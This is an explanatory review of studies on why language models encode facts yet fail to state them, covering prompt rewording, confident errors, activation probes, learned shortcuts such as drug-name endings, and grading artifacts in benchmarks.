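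Thinking helped less in models not trained for it, which the researchers prompted to reason step by step. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 recovered about 34% and Gemma 3 27B about 21%. With thinking, the models trained for it became more consistently correct across the eight responses. The three larger Gemma models became more likely to get at least one response right but less likely to get nearly all right, so some of their apparent recoveries may come from more varied guesses.

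Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. It also reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

The recall rates with thinking are slightly too high because the profiles count a fact as known if the model passes either with or without thinking. Some facts that a model knew without thinking became unknown when thinking was turned on, so a user who leaves it on would not get those facts.

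Every question in WikiProfile also depends on a single stated fact. A doctor choosing a drug has to combine several, such as the patient's diagnosis, the contraindications and the other medicines on the chart, and may do so in a long conversation. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would fail to use a stored fact in that setting.

### Errors on facts a model has just given

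Another way to show that a model has a fact is to check that it answers the question correctly several times before changing the prompt. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three small open models each question six times, once at temperature zero and five times at 0.5. (A hallucination is a fluent but false output.) They treated the fact as known if all six answers were correct and as missing if none were. They set aside questions with mixed results.

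*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) used the same method and published the full counts. The models answered correctly all six times on about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and about a third of those in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They answered only 3% to 5% of the questions correctly on some attempts but not all. When the prompt stays the same, as it did across these six attempts, knowledge looks almost all-or-nothing. The test couldn't detect facts that a model gives under one wording but not another.

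The researchers then asked about the known facts under new prompts, meant to resemble ordinary use or to apply mild pressure. Some were plain requests for accurate answers. Others were written in the voice of a character, such as a hesitant person asking for help with hard questions. A longer prompt, with deliberate typos, described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a difficult test. Bob was the weaker student, and half marks were enough to pass. The harshest prompt began with three questions paired with false answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H.

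| New prompt | Errors on known facts, TriviaQA | Errors on known facts, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic request | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Character's voice | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three false answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

The ranges cover Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The realistic requests come from *HACK*, and the false answers come from the 2024 study. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

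The instruction may not have caused that error, because the prompt format also changed. The original prompts included three worked examples, but most of the new ones included only one. The table shows how often a model fails to give a fact it knows when the prompt changes, but it can't isolate the effect of asking for the truth or of writing like Bob.

Simhi and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers by adding an instruction to be factual and precise despite any issues in the text. It corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts but only 1% to 3% of those on missing facts. They take this as evidence that the two kinds of error need different remedies. The difference is real, but the wording of the instruction may have had little to do with it. When the prompt already asked for truthful answers, adding a second, similar request still corrected 17% to 34% of the known-fact errors. The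 models answered these questions correctly under most prompts, so almost any further change to the prompt might have restored some of the answers.

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues tested their division of errors into known-fact and missing-fact by shifting the models' activations in a direction associated with correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the known-fact errors and 5% to 7% of the missing-fact errors. The method adds no outside information, so at least some of the supposedly missing facts may have been in the weights. They also found that different models rarely made the same mistakes on facts they both knew. The similarity between their sets of errors was 0.09 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical.

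### Wrong and confident

Users and developers often rely on low confidence to flag wrong answers, so they can miss an error when a model is confident in it despite having the right answer stored. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make such errors, using the Alice and Bob prompt and another in the voice of a child asking for help with a school project.

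They measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. To compute semantic entropy, they sampled many answers and grouped those that meant the same thing. If the answers fall into many groups, the model is uncertain.

They then chose the cutoff t that minimised

(wrong answers with confidence above t) + (correct answers with confidence below t).

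They set the cutoff using equal numbers of wrong and correct answers. Correct answers are far more common on known facts, so without this balance the cutoff would have been lower and more errors would have counted as confident. Even with it, between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts counted as confident.

"Confident" here means only that an answer is above the cutoff, which was a first-token probability of 0.5 for one version of Mistral. About 20% of that version's errors had a probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9, so its users would get even less warning.

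Confident errors also recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, the sets of confident errors under the two prompts had a similarity of 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. For some facts, the model therefore seems to favor a wrong answer strongly enough to give it instead of the correct one under several prompts.

*HACK* extended the test to 56 realistic prompts and found that 9% to 43% of the errors were confident, though errors were uncommon. On Natural Questions, Mistral gave wrong answers under realistic prompts for about 9% of the facts it had answered correctly six times in a row. It was confident, as measured by token probability, in about 40% of those errors, or roughly 4% of the facts it knew.

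### Einstein or Witten

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether newer models can use facts that they give correctly when asked about them separately. They wrote 2,925 questions, each describing a scientist and offering two similar candidates. In one, the description fits both Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten until it adds that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the correct answer is Witten.

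In separate conversations, each model also answered two yes-or-no questions about the deciding fact, one for each candidate. In this example, the questions would be whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. The researchers tested four models, each at a lower and a higher thinking setting.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking chose the wrong scientist 699 times. In 424 of those cases (60.66%), it answered both yes-or-no questions correctly. Across the eight settings, this share ranged from 36% to 80%. Hu and colleagues conclude that many errors come from failing to use available facts rather than from lacking them.

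Two yes-or-no questions are easy to pass by luck, however. Suppose a model answers at random whenever it doesn't know a fact. If it has to guess at least one of the two, it is as likely to get exactly one right as to get both right or both wrong. The number of lucky pairs is then O − N, where O is the number of cases with exactly one right answer and N the number with none. If B is the number with both right, the number in which the model knew both facts is

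K = B − (O − N).

For Claude with low thinking, B is 424, O is 266 and N is 9, so K is 167, or 24% of the errors instead of 61%.

| Model and thinking | Wrong scientist chosen | Both facts right | After correcting for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 699 | 61% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 182 | 36% | below zero |
| GPT-5.2, low | 344 | 58% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 300 | 53% | 11% |
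| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 73 | 78% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 92 | 80% | 61% |

The last two columns are shares of the cases in which the model chose the wrong scientist. The correction is rough, as the impossible result for Claude with high thinking shows. Models don't guess yes or no at random. In 73% of the cases where Claude with low thinking got exactly one of the two questions right, it had answered no to both. A habit of saying no to anything unfamiliar could make the corrected figure either too high or too low. Still, the correction shows that 60.66% isn't a reliable estimate of how often Claude knew both facts.

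Gemini's results are the strongest evidence that a model knew facts it failed to give, because Gemini rarely missed a yes-or-no question. But it also made few errors, and it wrote the scientist questions, which may have helped it.

Having the facts helped. Claude with low thinking chose the wrong scientist in 19% of cases when it had answered both yes-or-no questions correctly, and in 40% when it hadn't. At all eight settings, missing the fact that rules out the wrong candidate, such as Einstein's Nobel Prize, led to more errors than missing the fact about the right candidate.

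When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, Claude's errors fell from 699 to 5, and six of the eight settings had no errors. So the models could compare two people when given the facts. But a test that supplies the facts doesn't show whether the models' own knowledge of them was missing or brittle.

Hu and colleagues suspected that models are drawn to strong associations, but a simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors, because all eight settings did better when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Confidence wasn't a reliable sign of error either. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning reported an average confidence of 85 out of 100 for both right and wrong answers.

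A second test didn't require models to recall obscure facts. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions, similar to asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, although people would usually walk such a short distance. Claude got 16.2% of the questions wrong and GPT-5.2 got 8.8% wrong. Both models very likely knew that a car wash needs a car, so these errors concern how they used what they knew.

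### Knowing a list and using it

Some questions require a whole set of facts. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeBerg*, give the example of a question that requires sorting and counting the 88 official constellations. They built 4,800 multiple-choice questions from 1,183 such lists, most of them much shorter, and distinguished three places where a model can fail: completeness (having every item on the list), awareness (recognising that the question depends on that list) and application (sorting, counting or comparing the items correctly).

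They tested 11 open models on both writing out the lists and answering the questions. The lists were poor, scoring from 5 to 37 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and wrong items. The models answered 16% to 44% of the questions correctly, compared with the 10% to 12.5% expected from random guessing.

A model that could write out more of a list was no more likely to answer the question about it correctly (correlation 0.002). Qwen3.5-27B had the highest accuracy on the questions, 44.2%, but scored only 12.2 on the lists. Mistral-Small-24B scored 33.3 on the lists and 19.9% on the questions. A poor list therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the facts, since it may hold items that it doesn't produce when asked for all of them at once.

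Zhang and colleagues then changed the prompt to see which kind of help worked.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 31.9% |
| Model lists relevant items first | 33.3% |
| Prompt supplies the full list | 33.9% |
| Model reasons step by step | 34.1% |
| Prompt supplies the list and the model reasons | 46.8% |

Supplying the list added 2.0 points and step-by-step reasoning added 2.2, but together they added 14.9. Most of the gain required both the facts and a way to work through them. Fixing either problem alone may leave the answer wrong, so an error can't always be assigned to one cause.

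The researchers nevertheless tried to assign causes by reading 100 errors from Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model that scored 65% on the questions when it reasoned step by step. They attributed 42 errors to completeness, 38 to application, 17 to awareness and the other three to faults in the test. With only 100 errors, the difference between 42 and 38 could easily be chance. "Completeness" also covers both missing and brittle knowledge, because a model can omit an item from its reasoning that it would give if asked directly.

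### Percentages of different things

The percentages from these studies can't be averaged into a single estimate of how often models hold the facts they get wrong, because each study defines holding a fact differently and calculates its percentage from a different total.

| Study | Evidence that the model has the fact | What counts as a failure | Percentage of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues | Passes one of two tests with a Wikipedia passage | Fails any of four questions | All facts |
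| Simhi and colleagues, *HACK* | Six correct answers under one prompt | Wrong answer under a new prompt | Facts answered correctly six times |
| Hu and colleagues | Two correct yes-or-no answers | Chooses the wrong scientist | Wrong choices |
| Zhang and colleagues | Researchers' reading of the response | Chooses the wrong option | 100 sampled errors |

Two of the studies disagree even when their results are put on the same basis. In *HACK*, Gemma-2-9B answered 7,904 of the Natural Questions correctly all six times and 13,762 incorrectly all six times. With the Alice and Bob prompt, it got 9% of the known answers wrong, or about 710. If it still got the other 13,762 wrong, known facts accounted for only about 5% of its errors. Calderon and colleagues' closest model in size was Gemma 3 12B, which had encoded about 48% of the WikiProfile facts that it didn't know even with thinking.

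Much of the tenfold difference comes from the tests, though the models and questions also differ. *HACK* classes a fact as missing after six attempts with a single prompt, without trying another wording or a Wikipedia passage that might bring it out. It then tests each known fact with one new prompt. Calderon and colleagues do much more to bring out a stored fact, and then require the model to answer four questions correctly, in two directions. Their method finds more stored facts and gives the model more chances to fail to give them.

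This share can also vary within a single study. GPT-5 had encoded about 88% of the WikiProfile facts it failed to give without thinking. With thinking, it gave many more of the facts, and it had encoded about 75% of those it still failed to give.

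## What inside a model makes its knowledge brittle?

To explain why a model can encode a fact but fail to give it, researchers have studied the model's activations, the cues it learned during training, and the reasoning text it generates before answering. Nearly all of the work on activations uses open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so its findings may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

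### Separating true from false

To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs many true and false statements through a model and saves the activations at each statement's last token. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, these are 4,096 numbers per layer. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights but leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe separates new true statements from new false ones, the activations must contain information related to truth.

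In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether that information survives superficial changes to the text. They used a simple probe of this kind, another built from a small neural network, and a third method, P(True), which needs only the model's output. For P(True), they prompted the model to say whether a statement was correct, and the score was the probability the model gave to "correct" rather than "incorrect".

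They applied these methods to ten models from four families. Some statements came from True-False, a collection of simple facts. The team made the others by joining each question from MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA (school science questions) to one of its possible answers. They then added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, reordered the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. Because negation makes a true statement false, they switched the labels on the negated statements.

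They measured how unfamiliar each version was to a model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if it gives every token 1/50, the perplexity is 50. For a model with public training data, the team confirmed that text with low perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were common in the data.

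Each probe is judged by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the original True-False statements, all three methods reached at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B, and AUC fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of the line fitted to AUC against perplexity, so a more negative number means AUC fell faster.

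| Model | Neural probe, True-False | Neural probe, MMLU | P(True), True-False | P(True), MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 | −0.37 | −0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 | −0.64 | −1.95 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 | −0.70 | −1.08 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | 0.29 | −0.08 | 0.45 |

When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, AUC was higher at every level of perplexity but fell at least as fast as perplexity rose. The slope for the neural probe was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for all questions. Some of the advantage of the original wording could also come from the model having memorised benchmark questions (see the next section).

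A flat slope, like those of the Gemma models, can mean either that the model is robust or that the probe performed poorly from the start and had little room to get worse. The simple probe's slope for Gemma-3 4B rounds to 0.00 on all four datasets, with an error of 0.00, which would be strange for a working probe. Haller and colleagues similarly left the smallest Llama model out of their size comparison because its AUC on the original statements was only 0.59.

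The results also don't show whether larger models are more robust. Llama 70B was much more fragile than Llama 8B when measured with the neural probe, but less fragile when measured with P(True).

Perplexity doesn't explain every loss either. Translation hardly changed perplexity but lowered AUC sharply. Negation lowered the P(True) score but affected neither activation probe.

### Common topics and fragile topics

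Haller and colleagues did not find that a model's knowledge was more robust on the MMLU topics that its training text covers well. In Llama 3.1 8B, professional medicine had the steepest slope, −2.25, although its questions had the lowest perplexity and the model answered 79% of them correctly. Electrical engineering had one of the highest perplexities but a slope of only −0.20. The researchers suggest that more training text may not be enough to make knowledge robust.

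The slope calculation may have produced part of this result. The slopes are described as standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so at least one of the two variables must have kept its own scale. If that was perplexity, familiar topics would tend to get steeper slopes automatically. Suppose that typos triple perplexity, from 5 to 15 for a familiar topic and from 20 to 60 for a less familiar one, and that AUC falls by 0.2 in both. The slope for the familiar topic would be four times as steep.

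Question length may also affect the slope. Professional medicine questions are almost six times as long as those in clinical knowledge, where the model had the same accuracy but a slope of −0.93. Three history topics with even longer questions have the steepest slopes after professional medicine. Virology had the flattest slope, but it started with an AUC of 0.59, so the probe could barely separate true from false before anyone changed the text.

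### When the probe fails

A probe can fail even if the model's activations still contain the information, for example because it learned to rely on quirks of its training sentences. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes separated honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly on the original questions, but their AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. Those models had received extra training on wrong answers, so they aren't typical. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a probe that still reached 0.926 on rephrased answers to new questions, but the rephrasing only added words such as "Simply put" before the answer.

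Both experiments used a probe trained on the original wording, so they can't show whether the information had disappeared or only moved to a different pattern of activations. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered text. If a probe trained on statements with typos still can't separate true from false, a mismatch between training and test wording can't explain the failure. The researchers conclude that the model's internal representation of truth is itself fragile.

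Retraining answers the main objection but leaves others. The researchers chose the layer that worked best for the original statements and used it for the altered ones too, though another layer might have worked better for those. They also always read the activations at the last token, which may be a worse place to look in a Yoda-style sentence, where the last word is often different. Heavy typos can remove information from the text itself, and the study didn't test how much human readers could still understand. The results therefore show that truth becomes harder to read from the activations, but not that it is no longer there.

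### Stored, but hard to read

Other probing results suggest that models know more than their answers show. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, tested how often a probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones, and compared it with three methods that rank answers by the model's output probabilities. The probe's score was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based method, a gap equivalent to scoring 0.70 instead of 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B.

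One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma's output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three of them. The probe did so in all eight, although it gave its top choice, "Volvo Buses", only a 46.5% chance of being correct.

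The probe had an advantage over the output-based methods because it was trained on labelled answers to other questions of the same kinds, while they had no training. But it still had to rank answers to individual questions correctly. Doing so is better evidence of a stored fact than separating true from false statements in general, which might rely partly on a signal of the model's uncertainty.

Haller and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Gekhman and colleagues, though they seem to conflict, because the two studies made different comparisons. Gekhman and colleagues compared a model's internals with its output under one wording, taken from a standard template. Haller and colleagues compared different wordings of the same statement. A model could store a fact but represent it clearly only when the wording is familiar, in which case its knowledge would be brittle rather than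 missing.

Haller and colleagues' results offer some support for this. For Llama 3.1 8B, which is close in size to the models in *Inside-Out*, the neural probe lost accuracy no faster than P(True) on any of the four datasets, so the activations stayed at least as reliable as the output. The opposite was true for the 70-billion-parameter version. Testing the idea directly would require repeating the *Inside-Out* experiment with several wordings of each question.

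### The shape of a sentence

A model can also give correct answers by using a shortcut, a cue that often accompanied the right answer in training. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a cue by giving OLMo-2 models extra training on about 21,600 examples of Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. Facts about countries, for example, followed the pattern of "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". All of the patterns meant only that two things were related, so swapping one pattern for another shouldn't have affected the answer.

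| Test sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Words of opposite meaning, same pattern | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Random words, same pattern | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Same meaning, new pattern | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Pattern from another kind of fact | 42% | 51% | 40% |

Accuracy, the share of cases in which the model supplied the right name, fell by about half when a country fact appeared in a pattern that the model associated with another subject, such as musical genres. The model's knowledge would have looked solid in a test that used only the training sentences. Accuracy hardly fell when replacing words with their opposites made the sentence nonsensical, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", so the pattern had more influence than the meaning of the words.

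Zewe wrote in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that models often answered correctly even when a question was "complete nonsense". That is true of the opposites, but the models in the table were right less than a quarter of the time with random words.

The experiment shows that a model can learn this shortcut, but not how often ordinary training produces it. Shaib and colleagues looked for it in GPT-4o by asking for the sentiment of tweets. When words were replaced with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% for patterns they classed as familiar and 36% for the others. But they classed a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, so some of that difference comes from how they sorted the patterns. They also describe their GPT-4o results as speculative, because they couldn't confirm that its training included the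 relevant data.

### The end of a drug's name

Many drug names end in letters that indicate their class, such as "-cillin" in ampicillin and other penicillin antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real endings to made-up beginnings and asked ten models about the resulting names. Models often treated one of these, "dimicillin", as an antibiotic. They were generally more cautious with names in which both parts were invented.

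The team also measured how much three open models relied on the endings of 653 real drug names. They replaced the beginning of each name, the ending or both, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the correct description of the drug. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Name | Beginning | Ending | Probability of the correct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampicillin | Real | Real | 0.90 |
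| Dimicillin | Invented | Real | 0.70 |
| Ampiglimto | Real | Invented | 0.20 |
| Dimiglimto | Invented | Invented | 0.10 |

The full name raises the probability by 0.80 over that for a completely invented name. The ending alone adds 0.60, or 75% of the increase, and the beginning alone adds 0.10, or 12.5%. The remaining 12.5% appears only when both parts are real, which suggests that the model recognises the drug itself. The researchers classed each drug by whichever share was clearly the largest, so this one would count as driven by its ending.

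On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the name's ending for 206 drugs and on the whole name for 157. For another 250, it didn't reliably distinguish the real name from an invented one. Its accuracy was almost the same in the first two groups, at 80.1% and 78.8%. A score on this test therefore doesn't show whether a model knows a drug or only its class. The wrong options described unrelated drugs, which made the ending especially useful.

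Using the ending is reasonable, because the World Health Organization standardises many of these endings so that people can recognise a drug's class. A pharmacist would draw the same conclusion. But the inference can fail when drugs with similar names differ. OLMo-3-7B gave the antihistamine antazoline the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant. Models also rarely mentioned the ending when they explained their choices. In a sample of 70 drugs for which the team had classed answers as driven by the ending, three models gave a total of 172 correct answers and mentioned the ending in only seven of them.

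The shortcut may matter most for rare drugs. On the multiple-choice questions, OLMo relied more on the endings of drug names that appeared less often in its training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.21). The correlation was not significant on questions that asked whether a drug was suitable for a condition.

Rewording a question won't expose this shortcut, because the drug's name stays the same. All six questions about beltrazine in the earlier example contain its name. If many drugs ending in "-azine" carried a glaucoma warning, a model could answer all six correctly without having learned anything about beltrazine, and its knowledge would look robust. To detect the shortcut, a tester would have to ask about a drug with the same ending but a different warning.

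### Watching an answer flip

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tried to find where in a model's layers a new wording leads to a wrong answer, using school mathematics problems rather than factual questions. They made 677 pairs of problems by changing either the characters' names or the format of the numbers, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". Three models with seven or eight billion parameters solved the original but failed the altered version in 28.8% to 45.1% of all pairs.

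The researchers used the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to the activations of an earlier layer to show which token the model would choose if it stopped there. They looked for the first layer at which the two versions of a problem led to different tokens. This layer was earlier when the answer flipped. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the average was layer 9.1 for flipped answers and 11.6 for the rest.

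That difference is too small to reliably identify which answers will flip. Given one flipped pair and one stable pair from Mistral, the first layer of disagreement identifies the flipped one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Han and colleagues' index, which tracks whether the difference keeps growing in later layers, is right 68% of the time for Mistral, 59% for Llama-3 and 56% for Qwen2.5. In the earlier test of reordered options, the probability gap between a model's top two choices identified the flipped answer 85% of the time without any data from inside the layers, although those questions were easier to analyse.

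They then copied activations from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time, at the positions where the two texts differed. This restored the correct answer in 43 of 60 failures for Llama-3, 3 of 60 for Mistral and none for Qwen. They infer that Llama's failures pass through a few layers that researchers could correct, while the other models' failures are spread across layers. But even for Llama, the best repair corrected only 12.2% of the flipped answers.

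Another of their tests suggests that some wrong answers were nearly tied with the correct ones. For Qwen, switching off part of a single layer restored the correct answer in up to 29 of 60 failures. But the researchers tried every layer, and with that many attempts, some disturbances would be likely to reverse a near tie.

There is less evidence about layers for factual questions. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make other models fail. GPT-5 lost between 4.5% and 9.9% of its correct answers to a single paraphrase, and 12% to 26% to at least one of five. The paper also charts one small model's preference for the right or wrong answer layer by layer, but this is a single example and can't establish a general pattern.

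### How thinking helps

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking often brings out facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly. This is surprising because a question about a single fact has no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes two explanations and tests them on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One way thinking helps is by giving the model extra computation. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work it can do before producing a token. Each further token lets it run through all its layers again, using the results of earlier runs. To separate this effect from the content of the thinking, the thinking was replaced in one experiment with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions,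 a set of simple questions about people and things.

Writing the filler phrase only once helped less than repeating it, so the gain didn't come only from switching on the thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then got worse.

With normal thinking, accuracy was 27.9% and 56.9%, so the meaningless filler produced most of the gain on a single attempt. But filler did clearly worse than normal thinking when the researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and counted the questions with at least one correct answer, so the content of the thinking also mattered.

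The other explanation is priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered incorrectly without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement identifying the tenth king from the list and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off. It answered correctly again, but failed when meaningless filler of similar length replaced the list. The list may also have helped by ruling out the other kings. Across both datasets, facts taken from the model's thinking in this way improved its answers more than filler did.

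Priming may work because related facts make the prompt more like the training text that contained the answer. This may also be why a passage from Wikipedia brings out a fact when a direct question doesn't. The explanation would fit Haller and colleagues' finding that truth is easier to read when the wording is familiar, but nobody has yet tested the connection.

The facts a model recalls while thinking can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked these facts with a web search. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was correct in 71.1% of cases when all the recalled facts were true and in 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions explain part of that gap, since they lead to more errors in both the recalled facts and the final answer. The gap shrank but remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

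## When is apparent brittleness a product of the test?

An explanation of why a model lost a fact applies only if the model did lose it. A right answer can also turn wrong because of how the test works. The beltrazine question illustrates five ways this can happen.

| Rival explanation | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The paraphrase changed the question | "Which condition should beltrazine patients watch for?" could be about side effects | Give the new wording and the drug leaflet to someone who hasn't seen the original |
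| The grader rejected a correct answer | The model writes "optic nerve damage from high eye pressure", but the software looks for "glaucoma" | Have a person read every answer that flipped |
| The answer varies from run to run | The model says "gout" once in ten attempts, whatever the wording | Repeat the original wording as often as the new one |
| The first answer was lucky | The model picked glaucoma from four options without knowing | Require several correct answers without options before changing anything |
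| The model memorised an exam question | It has seen this question with its answer, but has learned nothing else about the drug | Ask for the fact in new questions that share no text with the exam |

### Paraphrases that ask something else

Even careful rewording can make a question ambiguous. After their original questions had passed a web-search check for ambiguity, Calderon and colleagues repeated the check on more natural rewordings and on the versions with a Wikipedia passage, and removed another 5.5% of the facts. Golsefid rejected 1,200 of 5,673 automatically altered mathematics problems, about a fifth, though some of the checks concerned the size of the change rather than its meaning.

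*Brittlebench* reports a much lower failure rate. In 99.8% of the cases judged, the altered question kept all the crucial information. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and did much of the judging, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

Testing several models is another way to check whether a paraphrase is faulty. If it is, most of the models that answered the original question correctly should get the paraphrase wrong. If only one of several strong models answers the original correctly and then gets the paraphrase wrong, the error is more likely to be that model's own.

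### Correct answers marked wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. One common method, likelihood scoring, counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice and ignores its written answer. If the prompt asks for a reply such as "I have chosen option B", the model's next word will probably be "I", and the probabilities of the letters at that point may be a poor guide to which option it would name. Another method counts the words that an answer shares with the reference, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference is "50 years".

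The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. When Gemini 2.0 Flash read the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under this method as 17 points, but twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so the range was probably 1.7.)

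The average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92. But automatic scoring wasn't a problem on MATH, where the software can tell that two differently written expressions are equal. The correlation there was 0.96 with either method.

These results are good evidence that rigid scoring can cause large swings in a benchmark score, but weaker evidence that a model's individual answers are stable. Three students graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, with one model per benchmark.

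| Benchmark | Model | Questions answered correctly under some templates but not others |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 12% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 14% |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma-2-9B | 20% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 32% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 34% |
| GPQA | Gemma-2-9B | 48% |

Hua and colleagues emphasise that 73% of the questions were answered either correctly every time or incorrectly every time, and conclude that the templates have minimal impact. But correctness still changed on the other 27%, and because people graded the answers, overly strict grading software can't explain those changes. Guessing may explain much of the GPQA figure, since those questions are very hard for a model of Gemma's size.

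The templates also did not reword the questions. On SimpleQA, most of them only added a sentence such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question". The study therefore can't show how accurately the models would answer reworded questions.

The later *Brittlebench* draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports that a single type of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases, although models with almost equal scores can easily swap places. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks under the most harmful change of each type.

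| Model | Typos and spacing | Characters added around the prompt | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 points | 0.8 points | 5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 points | 6.7 points | 0.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 points | 0.0 points |

Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points when researchers added characters such as spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt. They had asked the models to reply with an option letter, so the model may have chosen different options, or it may have replied in a form that the scoring didn't accept. Someone would have to read a sample of the lost answers to find out. The drop therefore doesn't refute the argument that scoring can make a model look brittle.

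Language models that grade answers can be sensitive to wording, as can the question-answering models in *Brittlebench*. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two grading prompts with the same meaning, using each 20 times on ten questions to choose the better of two responses. GPT-4o-mini's usual choice was the same under both prompts for eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for seven. Ten questions are very few, and choosing the better response is harder than comparing an answer with a reference.

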